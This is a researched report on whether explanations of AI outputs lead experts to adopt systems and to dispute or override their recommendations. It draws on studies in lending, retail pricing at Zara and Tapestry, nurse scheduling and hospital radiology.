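# Do explanations help experts adopt AI systems and dispute their outputs?

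## Explanations, reliance and overrides: the basic ideas

Explainable AI is a field of research that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a given output. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a component that explained its advice (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). Explanations matter more now because many of the most accurate models are too complex for anyone to understand by inspecting them. Organisations that give such a model to their staff often ask for explanations too, expecting that staff will then use it more readily and catch more of its mistakes.

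Suppose a self-employed carpenter applies to a bank to borrow 20,000 euros, and the loan officer's screen shows only "decline, 82% risk of default". This is black-box advice, meaning a recommendation without an explanation. The officer can go through the carpenter's file, but she cannot tell what the 82% is based on. The number may still sway her. In the loan task of *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), the odds that participants relied on the AI were about 3.4 times as high when its stated confidence was high as when it was low.

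Now suppose the screen also gives reasons: the carpenter's declared income halved last year, and the loan is large for that income. The officer knows that he bought a van last year and deducted the cost from his earnings. The reasons give her something specific to check, and she can check it because she is a domain expert, a person who knows the work the AI advises on, as opposed to the people who built the model.

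### Kinds of explanation

Explanations come in several forms, and each answers a different question. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) also used loan applications in its experiment, and it paired each form with a plain question a user might ask.

A feature attribution shows the officer which facts counted most by giving the amount each input pushed the output up or down. Suppose the average applicant's risk is 20%. The fall in income adds 38 points, the size of the loan adds 31, and a clean credit history subtracts 7, which gives the 82% on the screen. A widely used method called SHAP calculates these amounts using Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint result among players in game theory. It measures how much the output changes when a fact about the applicant is added, and averages that change over the different orders in which the facts could be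 added. For an X-ray, the equivalent is a heat map over regions of the image.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would alter the result. For the carpenter, it might be that the system would have recommended approval for a loan of 14,000 euros. This is the form a refused applicant can act on, and it also shows the officer how close the case was to approval. But a refusal usually has many counterfactuals, and somebody has to choose which to present. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a woman about her income and job tenure but withholds another true counterfactual, that the system would have approved her if she had been a man.

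The officer might prefer to see similar past cases. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which describes IBM's explanation software, recommends that loan officers judge whether an approval makes sense by looking at similar earlier applicants who also got loans. The officer then uses her expertise to decide whether the cases are really alike. Three earlier borrowers whose income halved because they lost customers are a poor comparison for a man whose income fell because he bought a van.

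A written rationale gives the reasons in ordinary prose, and today a language model usually writes it. Arya and colleagues describe an older method, in which developers train a model on past decisions and the explanations that loan officers wrote at the time. The model then returns a decision and a reason in the officers' vocabulary.

All of these explanations normally come from an extra procedure applied to a model that nobody can read. Some models, such as a short decision tree, are simple enough to read directly. The officer can follow the tree's branches and see that it outputs "decline" because income fell by more than 40% and the loan is more than half a year's income.

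The explanations so far concern one output, the carpenter's refusal. An explanation can also cover the whole model, for example by showing how predicted risk changes with income across all applicants, or by fitting a simple model that approximates the complex one. Arya and colleagues assign this kind to the bank executive, who cares less about any single applicant than about whether the system generally relies on sensible factors. It is of limited help to the loan officer, because income may be the most important factor across thousands of applications and still have had almost no effect on the one she is reviewing.

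### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince the officer without being true of the model, and the officer cannot tell from the screen whether it is true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the reasons shown with it for the model's actual reasons.

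Martens and colleagues imagine a lending model whose explanation cites employment stability, although the model doesn't use it. Suppose the carpenter's loan officer reads "unstable employment" but knows he has had steady work for fifteen years. She will think the system has made an error, but the error is in the explanation. The 82% came from his income and the size of the loan, and it could still be right. An officer who distrusts the self-employed would accept the same explanation and decline him for a reason that played no part in the calculation. An unfaithful explanation can therefore lead an officer to reject a correct output or to accept an output for a false reason. Written rationales especially carry this risk, since language models tend to explain themselves in ways that favour plausibility over faithfulness, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues.

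Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. For feature attributions, researchers can blank out the inputs that the explanation names as important and see whether the output changes. Such tests are indirect, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, rather than simply whether it is faithful. They also think developers' claims that a model is readable by design need testing.

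An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, so better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. In an invented example of theirs, a system highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlighting has nothing to do with how the system works, but users would still make better decisions with it because the explanations look silly exactly when the answer is wrong.

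Some researchers want an explanation to justify the model's conclusion rather than describe its computation. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI took this view in a talk that Stumpf, Teso and Daly summarise in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar. He treats an explanation as a well-founded argument that the conclusion is valid, however the model reached it. For the officer deciding about a carpenter, an argument whose facts and steps she can verify may be more useful than an accurate list of weights. It is less useful if she wants to know whether the model will make the same mistake with the next applicant who has bought a van.

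### What the officer can do with the advice

Adoption is the bank's or the officer's decision to start and continue using the system. Adherence is the share of the system's recommendations that the officer follows. A bank can adopt a system that its officers then largely ignore.

She disputes an output when she questions it, for instance by opening the carpenter's tax return to see why his income fell, even if she ends up agreeing with the output. She overrides the recommendation if she approves the loan against it, and the override is correct if the recommendation was wrong and her own decision was right. Both conditions matter when there are more than two options, because she could reject a mistaken refusal but lend on terms that the carpenter cannot meet.

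Overreliance is following a wrong recommendation, as when a loan officer takes a model's advice and turns away an applicant who would have repaid. Underreliance is rejecting a correct recommendation, as when she lends against the model's advice and the applicant defaults. Explanations can cause underreliance too. Martens and colleagues describe a credit officer who receives SHAP values for twenty features, cannot make sense of them, and from then on ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

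Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The officer shows it if she would normally have opened the tax return but doesn't after seeing "82%". Raees and Papangelis (2026), who review 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, list automation bias among the causes of overreliance. The two are distinct, because an officer who reads every page of the file and then mistakenly agrees with the system has overrelied without automation bias.

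Stumpf and colleagues distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record. An officer may distrust the system and still follow it because her manager wants a memo for every override.

In lending, as Stumpf and colleagues note, nobody ever finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If a loan officer wrongly follows an AI's recommendation to decline, her mistake is never discovered, but if she wrongly overrides one, the bank has a bad loan that she approved. She would therefore learn from her own record to fear underreliance far more than overreliance. This is one reason researchers use experiments in which they already know the correct answer for every case.

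### Two claims and the tension between them

Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanations, two of which match what organisations usually hope for. One is acceptance, where explanations make people more willing to adopt and use a system. The other is error-catching, where explanations reveal faulty reasoning in time for somebody to correct the output.

Both can be true at once only if the officer follows more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones. If she becomes more willing to agree with every recommendation, she will also be more willing to agree with the wrong ones. Adherence alone cannot show which of these has happened. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right two times in three, or on eight of twelve applications. An officer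 who follows eight of its recommendations could be right on all twelve applications if she follows only the correct ones, or on just four if she follows all four wrong ones and overrides four correct ones.

An experiment by He and colleagues shows the conflict. Its 306 online participants each decided on ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on seven of the ten. One group got only the advice, while four others could also consult explanations through a dashboard or a chat. The groups with explanations ended up agreeing with the AI in 85 to 89% of cases, against 74% for the group without. Their accuracy was 63 to 67%, against 62% without explanations, and the differences were not statistically significant. From these averages, we can estimate that participants with explanations followed right advice roughly 85 to 90% of the time, against 76% without,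 and wrong advice roughly 85 to 93% of the time, against 70%. The loss is clearest in cases where a participant's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Participants without explanations kept their answer in 57% of these cases on average, compared with 11 to 29% for those with explanations.

The participants were not loan officers, so the result is limited evidence about how AI would be used in a bank. This weakness is common, as 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

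Similar results appear outside lending. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied 1,626 online workers who judged beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions from a law-school admission test. Compared with a plain statement of the AI's confidence, explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Book reviews were a partial exception, since explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when that answer was wrong. The researchers tentatively suggest that this was because most people could see those mistakes unaided.

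Not every explanation raises agreement. In a pilot study of 121 laypeople by Jakubik and colleagues, participants followed wrong lending advice 62.0% of the time with no explanation and 62.5% of the time when they saw importance scores for each feature. The rate was 70.9% among those who saw a forecast of the profit or loss from each choice, though the study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference. The feature scores described the model as a whole and were the same for every applicant, so they could not have shown anyone which recommendations were wrong.

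Some evidence is more hopeful. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports the finding in its title. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) discusses a result of this kind alongside the discouraging ones and describes it as a matter of costs and benefits in particular scenarios. The officer, for example, is more likely to check a reason when checking takes little effort compared with the harm a mistake would do. Most people in Bansal and colleagues' study seem not to have checked. Among those who saw explanations and whose written accounts the team analysed, 42% said they had used the explanation, many of them to read faster or to weigh against their own view, and only 5% said they had used it to test the AI's reasoning.

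## Whether explanations lead people to adopt a system

Asking for explanations, trying a system, continuing to use it and following its advice are four different things, and the bank can't assume that one will lead to another. Suppose its loan officers say that seeing a new AI system's reasons would persuade them to use it, so the bank pays for explanations. Six months later, one officer has never logged in, another has gone back to reading files on her own after trying the system for a week, and a third opens it for every application but decides exactly as she would have without it. All three may have been sincere when they asked for reasons.

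Workplace evidence is mixed on whether explanations lead people to adopt a system. Making a system easier to understand went with higher adherence at a clothing chain, lower adherence at an accessories company and no measurable change at a hospital. Many researchers approach the question through algorithm aversion, which *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) defines as a preference for human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally outperform them. The paper also describes a softer form, in which people prefer a human in the abstract without clear evidence about who does better. Explanations ought to help if people are averse to algorithms because they can't see how they work.

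### What professionals say they want

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, ranging from spam filters to battle management. They included former military staff, government scientists and consultants. The interviews averaged 23 minutes. Among other things, the researchers asked participants how somebody had explained the AI to them, whether they wanted to know more about how such systems work, and whether they could recall a time when knowing more would have helped.

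The researchers expected everyone to want explanations, and better ones than they were getting. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. Just three said explicitly that they wanted to know how the AI works, and one said they didn't need explanations at all. Demand for explanations was low given that the consent form said people call AI systems black boxes and that the research would help tailor explanations to participants' needs. If anything, that wording encourages people to say they want explanations.

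The other half may still have been curious about the system. Several participants wanted to understand it but did not expect to do so by reading an explanation on a screen. They preferred to change the inputs and see what happened, or to ask an engineer they trusted. One analyst, who had worked with predictive models for intelligence analysis, described changing one variable at a time to learn how a tool worked, and sometimes repeating the analysis by hand to see whether the answers agreed. This analyst would not use a tool without understanding it, but a heat map or a list of weights would not necessarily have provided that understanding.

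The analyst also had to brief commanders, and disliked giving them a system's answer that nobody in the room could explain. Thirteen of the 18 participants talked about what other people needed explained, and such remarks were more common than remarks about their own needs. An organisation's demand for explanations may therefore come partly from people who have to defend a system to a client, a court or a superior. Meeting that demand could get a system approved without making its users more inclined to follow its advice.

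The researchers recruited through their own professional contacts, and most participants developed, evaluated or managed systems, so the figure of one half is not an estimate for loan officers or radiologists. Four participants described themselves as end users, but none had that as their main job at the time. The interviews are better evidence that people differ in what they want from explanations. Two people with the same job title could want quite different things, and some wanted an explanation only after the system had done something strange.

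### Trying a system and continuing to use it

People have to use a system and get an output before an explanation of that output can help them. Simkute, Luger and colleagues (2024), in *It is there, and you need it*, studied a natural science research centre where many people had not reached that point. The centre's developers had built AI software to analyse more data than people could process by hand, but the scientists didn't use it much. The first author spent four days working alongside both groups and interviewed five developers and managers, and five scientists who were all doctoral students.

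When the scientists showed her how they would use the software, all of them struggled with the command line, where users type commands instead of clicking buttons. One called the installation "absolute hell". Another had been unable to analyse a store of biological data at all. They wanted up-to-date instructions with an explanation of each line of code, so that they could adapt the code to their own work. The developers had assumed that scientists would already know this, or that someone else in their group would handle it.

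The scientists also couldn't tell what the software would do for their projects. They were willing to spend time on it once they saw how it was relevant, but the developers tended to describe its technical parameters and hope that users would discover the applications by experimenting. The scientists at this centre lacked an explanation of what the software was useful for, which explainable AI doesn't supply. A scientist deciding whether to spend a month learning a tool for counting cells needs to know whether it works on her type of image. She needs to know why it marked a particular cell only much later, if at all.

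This fits the technology acceptance model, a standard theory of why people adopt new technology, which Simkute and colleagues use as background. According to the model, people decide largely on how useful they expect the technology to be and how much effort they expect it to take. A later version adds social influence, since people are more willing to accept a system that those around them accept. Neither version treats explanations as a separate factor. Explanations could raise adoption by making a system seem more useful or easier to use, but reading them can also add effort.

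These obstacles show why low uptake is weak evidence that a system needs explanations. Adding a feature attribution to every result wouldn't have helped the scientist who couldn't install the software. The sample was five students at one institution, so it can't show how common such obstacles are.

### Price recommendations at Zara

The fashion chain Zara provides a rare record, over several years, of whether managers followed a system's recommendations. At the end of each season its shops hold a clearance sale of ten to twelve weeks, and a manager for each country sets the prices, usually once a week. From 2008 Zara gave these managers a system that forecast demand and recommended prices to maximize revenue. A trial in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. The managers' pay rose with their revenue, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations without being told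 to.

Zara's managers often didn't follow the system's recommendations, even where they had to use it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analysed the winter sale of 2010 in 56 countries. In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers had to use the system but could override it, and they followed 61.0% of its recommendations on average. In franchise countries, where another firm owned the shops and could ignore the system entirely, managers followed 46.4%.

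Managers mostly cut prices further than the system advised. The median recommendation was no cut that week, while the median decision was a cut of about 20%. The researchers attribute this to a rule of thumb that managers had used for years, which was to lower the price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. The system was designed to maximize revenue, even if that left clothes unsold. Suppose a shop has 100 coats and could sell 60 of them at 50 euros or all 100 at 25 euros. Selling 60 brings in 3,000 euros and selling all 100 brings in 2,500, but a manager can see the 40 unsold coats and can't see the extra 500 euros. Consistent with this explanation, managers in own-store countries were 0.9 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation for each additional week that an item's stock would last, and franchise managers were about 1.0 points more likely.

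In the summer of 2011, Zara's system began to show managers their results on the measure it was designed to maximise, which was the revenue from the sale as a share of what the initial stock would have fetched at full price. This had no significant effect on franchise managers' adherence. A year later, Zara added each manager's own result for the same products in the same week of the previous year for comparison. Adherence in the franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the own-store countries. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think the number on its own had meant little to managers, just as a blood test result means little to a patient who doesn't know the normal range.

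They call adding the comparison an improvement in interpretability, but it is far from an explanation in this report's sense. The displays showed a manager what the system was aiming for and how well her own decisions met that goal, but neither showed why the system recommended keeping the coats at 50 euros. If this information raised adherence, a bank might do better to show its officers how their loans have performed than the weights behind the 82%.

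The size of the effect is also uncertain. Zara changed the display for everyone at once, so the researchers had to use the own-store managers as a comparison group, even though those managers had helped request the changes. The researchers describe the result as preliminary, but they argue that the change did more than remind people that the system existed, because the first change to the screen would have done that too and it didn't work.

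The gain was very uneven. For franchises, adherence rose by an estimated 15.3 points among the quarter of managers with the lowest adherence beforehand and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter with the highest. Some of this difference would probably have occurred anyway, because people who have an unusually low or high season tend to move back towards the average in the next one, but that can't explain the overall rise. Even after both changes, average adherence stayed below 70%.

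### A simple model that staff overruled

For *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at Tapestry, the accessories company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Tapestry's employees decide how many of each product to send to each shop. In the experiment, they received recommendations from two models, each used for half of the decisions. One model was simple enough for the employees to understand. It took a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, according to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. The other used machine learning on 16 weeks of sales and information about promotions and holidays, and employees could not follow how it produced its recommendations.

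When employees felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from a model they couldn't understand. They also made better decisions with it than with a simple model that performed about as well. When employees who felt this uncertain overruled the simple model, shops ran out of stock more often and sold less.

To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 people, ten of whom made the stocking decisions. They found what they call "overconfident troubleshooting". When a recommendation contradicted an employee's judgement, she would look into how the simple model had arrived at it and build a story about where it had gone wrong. Suppose the model recommends sending 40 handbags to a shop where she would have sent 25. She knows that the number is based on the last three weeks, remembers that one of those weeks was unusually busy, and concludes that 40 is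 too high. Even if she is right about that week, 25 may not be the better number. She couldn't troubleshoot the machine learning model in this way because she couldn't see how it arrived at its recommendations.

This result counts against the hope that explanations will both increase acceptance and help people catch errors. The employee at Tapestry examined the model's reasons and objected to them, as an organisation would want from someone who catches errors, but her objections weren't good enough on average. Still, an employee who can't question a model will also let through its worst recommendations, and the gain at Tapestry depended on the black-box model being a good one, so it doesn't follow that organisations should hide how their models work.

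The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of understanding the model. The two models used different data, and employees knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine learning model. The researchers call this social proofing and give it a large role in their explanation. People who are unsure what to do look to others with the same background, and here those others had apparently vouched for the model. Brown quotes the researchers as saying that the combination of peer involvement and a model nobody could interrogate raised acceptance. Employees might have been much less willing to accept a black-box model from an outside vendor.

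Staff at Tapestry and Zara learned different things about their systems, which may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. Zara's managers learned what their system was trying to achieve, and the researchers think this made them less attached to their own goal of clearing stock. Tapestry's employees could see the steps behind each number, which gave them specific steps to dispute. A loan officer might similarly cooperate more after learning that the model is built to predict missed payments over five years, and less after reading that it took 38 points off the carpenter's score for a fall in income she can explain.

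### Control and experience as rival causes

If explanations don't reliably persuade people to adopt a system, some control over its output might. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey concluded that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly, according to the subtitle of their paper on algorithm aversion, which Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite. The idea is appealing because people no longer have to either accept a number they believe is wrong or throw it out. An officer who thinks the model has misread the carpenter's income could lower his estimated risk from 82% to 75% and keep the rest of the model's work.

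Professionals also seem to object to losing control itself, and explanations don't address that objection. Simkute and colleagues review research in which experienced weather forecasters felt that automation made them passive and kept them from analysing data the way they preferred, and medical staff resisted AI tools they saw as a threat to their clinical autonomy.

Zara's managers had a lot of control, since they could change any price and the system would recalculate its revenue forecast. They still rejected between two-fifths and just over half of its recommendations. The study counted any change of price as a departure, but the averages suggest that the changes were larger than the slight adjustments Dietvorst and colleagues had in mind. In own-store countries, managers changed 39% of the prices, and the average difference across all prices, changed and unchanged, was 11.6%, so the changed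 prices must have differed from the recommendation by roughly 30% on average.

This need not contradict Dietvorst and colleagues, whose claim is about whether people will use an algorithm at all. Control may get people to use a system while leaving them free to disregard most of its recommendations. The franchise managers, who had the most freedom, followed the system least. But the own-store managers also all worked at Zara's headquarters, where they could see how their colleagues used the system, while franchise managers made their decisions in separate firms. Peer influence, which the researchers also found at Tapestry, could explain the gap just as well as control could. Control can't explain the Tapestry result, because employees there were equally free to overrule both models.

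The other candidate is experience of the system working. People may come to rely on a system because they have seen good results, even if they have little interest in how it works. There is some sign of this at Zara. In the researchers' simplest statistical model, adherence was about 1.3 percentage points higher for each earlier sale in which a manager had used the system. Their more elaborate models, which also allow for differences between countries and between sales, put the figure at more than 25 points. That is too large to take at face value. Every manager gains one sale's experience with each sale that passes, so those models can barely distinguish experience from the passage of time. All the models link more experience to higher adherence, but managers who were gaining experience were also getting new displays and watching their colleagues, which could also have raised adherence.

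Experience can also put people off a system. Simkute and colleagues cite research on intelligence workers who used an AI system less, or abandoned it, after seeing it perform badly. That is reasonable if the system is poor, but it is a problem when a few memorable failures outweigh a good record or when users see only one type of mistake. Loan officers, for example, never see whether refused applicants would have repaid, so they could work with a model for ten years and still have a skewed idea of how good it is.

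Experience and explanation also overlap more than the word "rival" implies. The comparison with last year that raised adherence at Zara was a record of results, presented as an aid to understanding. It wasn't quite evidence that the system worked, because it only compared a manager's results with her own past results. If she had overridden the system in both years, she had no direct evidence of what its prices would have earned. The analyst in Hoffman and colleagues' interviews who changed inputs and checked the answers by hand was gaining experience with the system while working out an explanation of it. A bank could give its officers a similar trial period, on old cases with known outcomes, before asking them to follow a system.

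None of these studies varied explanations, control and experience separately, so their effects on adoption can't be ranked. But the studies do show that it isn't safe to credit an explanation with a rise in adoption when users also received training, gained the ability to adjust the output or saw a few months of good results.

### Explanations that nurses liked

In most hospitals, ward managers schedule nurses' shifts weeks in advance and largely by hand, taking into account rest periods, qualifications and staff wishes. There is some evidence that explanations help people adopt AI systems for this task. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, used with 156 nurses, that drew up whole schedules and explained its workload predictions with SHAP values. Nurses who engaged more with the explanations were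 also more satisfied. The explanations may have increased their satisfaction, but nurses who already like a system are also more likely to explore its features.

Rollwagen and colleagues tested the question more directly with a system that suggests single changes to an existing plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when a shift has too many staff. The 16 participants at a hospital were 12 ward managers or assistant managers and four registered nurses. Each used two versions of the screen, in varying order. Both versions offered six suggestions, which participants could accept or decline individually. One version also showed a short reason under each suggestion, for example that it would reduce overstaffing. These reasons were faithful but incomplete, because the software took them from the part of its scoring that the change improved most.

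Eleven participants found the explanations meaningful and useful, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Participants made 32 favourable remarks about explanations in this part of the study and four unfavourable ones. One participant, who was sceptical of the system in general, said they would definitely need explanations.

Yet participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions when given reasons and 4.44 when not. Their confidence in their decisions was also nearly identical, at 5.75 and 5.69 on a seven-point scale, and the questionnaires on trust and user experience showed no significant differences. If the hospital had asked its staff whether explanations made them more willing to accept the system's advice, some would have said yes, but their decisions would not have supported that answer.

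With 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The reasons were also very brief, and a few participants did not notice them. A reason such as "reduction of overstaffing" adds little to what a ward manager can already see in the plan. A fuller explanation might have changed more decisions, although three participants already complained of too much text. The study lasted a single session, so it can't show whether people who like explanations keep using a system for longer. Some participants reported growing more confident during the session as they got used to the screens, which is consistent with experience mattering. Several also wanted the software to provide a starting point that they could adjust, because it had no information about what colleagues had asked for.

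The reasons did change where participants looked, as measured by eye-tracking glasses. The median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions and their reasons rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. The plan was where a ward manager could have seen, for example, that a change would leave the night shift without an experienced nurse. Some of this lost attention is unavoidable, since extra text takes time to read. But Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that people had also begun to rely on the reasons instead of checking, and that the presence of a reason reassured them without their weighing its content. The study did not score the suggestions as good or bad, so it is unknown whether the lost attention led to worse decisions.

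## How an expert uses an explanation to dispute an output

An expert can rarely tell from an explanation alone that an output is wrong. The expert also needs something to compare it with, such as a ward manager's shift plan, a tax return or an earlier scan.

### The steps of a dispute

Suppose the loan officer reads the carpenter's file and concludes that he will repay, then sees the system's 82% and its advice to decline. She checks the feature attribution to find out where they differ. The largest item is the 38 points for his fall in income. His tax return shows that business was as good as ever and that his income fell only because he deducted the van. She then has to decide what this means for the loan.

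Even if the officer is right about the van, the system may still be right to recommend against the loan. Subtracting the 38 points leaves a risk of 44%. The true figure may be lower, since the loan is also smaller relative to what he really earned, but it could easily remain above the average applicant's 20%. She might approve the loan, offer a smaller one or decline.

A dispute can fail at any of these steps. If the officer reads the recommendation before the file, she may never form a view of her own, so some systems show the recommendation only after the user has entered an answer. If she and the system make the same mistake, she has no reason to dispute the output. If she can't tell where she and the system differ, she has to go through the whole file again. Without outside evidence on that point, she can only choose between her own judgement and the system's number.

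An explanation mainly helps experts find where they and the system differ. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should be transparent because practitioners who understand how a model reaches its recommendations can decide whether to keep or change their own judgements. That is plausible, but practitioners also need time and evidence to check what they have understood.

### Four places where the difference can lie

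The system may have a wrong input. Suppose a clerk typed the carpenter's income as 24,000 euros instead of 42,000. An expert can spot the mistake in a feature attribution that displays the income next to the points, or in a written rationale that quotes the figure. A counterfactual can also reveal it. If it shows that the system would approve him at an income of 40,000 euros, and his tax return shows 42,000, something is wrong with the data. This kind of disagreement is the easiest to settle because the right number is in a document.

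The system may instead lack a fact that the officer knows, such as the purchase of the van. No explanation can show the missing fact, but a full list of inputs lets her notice that equipment purchases aren't on it. A list of only the three most important inputs wouldn't be enough, because the purchase might have ranked fourth. Similar past cases can also help her notice how the carpenter differs from them.

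Sometimes the officer accepts all the facts but thinks the system gives one of them the wrong weight. The carpenter's clean credit history took only 7 points off his risk, and she would have taken off 20. A feature attribution shows the system's weight most directly, but his file isn't enough to determine which weight is right. That would take the repayment records of many similar borrowers. The developers fitted the model to such records, so its weight may be better founded than hers.

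An unexpected weight can therefore be a good reason for an expert to doubt herself. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports experiments in which 149 German estate agents predicted apartment prices and 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who first saw an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better judges of their own ability, mainly when that logic differed from theirs, and they delegated more often and more effectively. A loan officer who discovers an unexpected weight faces a similar choice between distrusting the model and her own judgment, although the participants in these experiments were not disputing particular outputs.

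A rule can also be sound in general but not apply to a particular case. A sharp fall in income is a bad sign for an employee, who has probably lost a job or some hours, but a self-employed person's declared income can fall because he deducted more that year. A short decision tree shows the officer that the rule makes no exception for the self-employed. Similar cases can reveal the problem if the comparison borrowers are all salaried. A feature attribution is less useful, because 38 points for a fall in income looks the same whether or not the model treats the two groups differently.

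The categories overlap, since the officer could describe the van as a missing fact or as the reason the rule gives the wrong result. The distinction is still useful because it can help her decide what to look up. This all assumes that the explanation is faithful, since she learns nothing about the 82% by checking a reason the model didn't use.

### Three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is one of the most detailed accounts of experts questioning AI at work, and the AI in it gave no explanations. The researchers studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. Over ten months they watched radiologists work for more than 500 hours, documented more than 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews.

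The researchers compared three departments. Chest radiologists looked for lung cancer, breast radiologists looked for breast cancer, and paediatric radiologists estimated bone age, a measure of whether a child's skeleton is developing normally. Each department had a neural-network tool whose published results were comparable to specialists' judgements. The radiologists formed their own opinion first and then looked at the AI's result, which differed from theirs in most of the cases the researchers observed. Only the chest radiologists regularly made the AI's result part of their final judgement.

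The chest tool circled spots on a CT scan that might be nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. When it circled a spot that a radiologist had not noted, he zoomed in and scrolled back and forth through the neighbouring slices of the scan. He changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density, and checked the patient's earlier scans for changes in it. Lebovitz and colleagues call this work of relating the AI's claim to one's own "AI interrogation". One radiologist who examined three unexpected circles this way rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another looked at two and decided they were normal parts of the bones.

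These radiologists used the tool's circle to find a spot, then used the ample detail in the scan to determine, as best they could, whether it was a nodule. They did not find out why the tool had circled it, but whether it was a nodule was what mattered for the patient. They came to value the tool enough that when it failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist set the case aside, messaged and then phoned the technician, and only reluctantly finished without it.

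The breast radiologists' tool also marked places on an image, but the radiologists mostly dismissed marks they hadn't expected. Each assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case, on average. One couldn't see why the tool had marked some calcium deposits and not others that looked identical to her. Radiologists who were worried about an area also wouldn't cancel a biopsy just because the tool hadn't marked that area.

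Lebovitz and colleagues describe the breast radiologists as unengaged, which may be a little harsh. If a radiologist has already compared a spot with earlier mammograms, a second look may add little. But dismissing the tool can also have drawbacks. In one case a radiologist called a patient back for more images of an area that the tool had not marked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged the area benign. Taking the tool's result into account might have spared the patient the visit, although nobody could know whether the area was benign without following the patient's health for longer.

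Estimating bone age was the most straightforward of the three tasks. A radiologist compared an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook with one standard image for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which was more precise than the textbook allowed, and the radiologists did not know how it arrived at them. When they disagreed with it, they looked again at the same X-ray and textbook. One radiologist put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, while the tool put it between 9 and 10, closer to 10. She tried to work out why, found nothing new and kept her own answer.

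The radiologists wondered whether the tool was relying on the wrist bones, and one said they might disagree with it if it was. An explanation such as a heat map could have shown whether they disagreed with the tool over how much weight it gave those bones. The underlying algorithm could produce heat maps, but Urbanside had not implemented them.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three factors explain why only the chest radiologists questioned the AI in depth: whether the tool could reduce their uncertainty, how much time they had, and how rich their other evidence was. Chest radiologists knew that they sometimes missed nodules, and they could examine a CT scan in many ways. Breast radiologists were often uncertain too, but they had less time and thought the tool added little. Paediatric radiologists had little doubt to begin with and only one X-ray to consult. Because the departments differed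 in several of these ways at once, the study can't show which factor mattered most. It also has no data on long-term patient outcomes, so it doesn't show that the chest radiologists' diagnoses became more accurate.

The researchers expect explanations to make this kind of questioning easier, but not to guarantee that busy people will do it. *Unlocking the black box* (Hassan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this from scenario-based interviews with 28 clinicians in Norway and Egypt. Explanations led the clinicians to question the AI more and made them more willing to revise judgements that it contradicted, though a revision is an improvement only when the original judgement was wrong.

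### Disputes without explanations

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score since 2016 without seeing any reasons for it. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. The original version predicted whether a child would be placed outside the home and whether somebody would report the family again. If the placement score is 18 or more, the system labels the investigation mandatory, and only a supervisor can approve a decision not to investigate.

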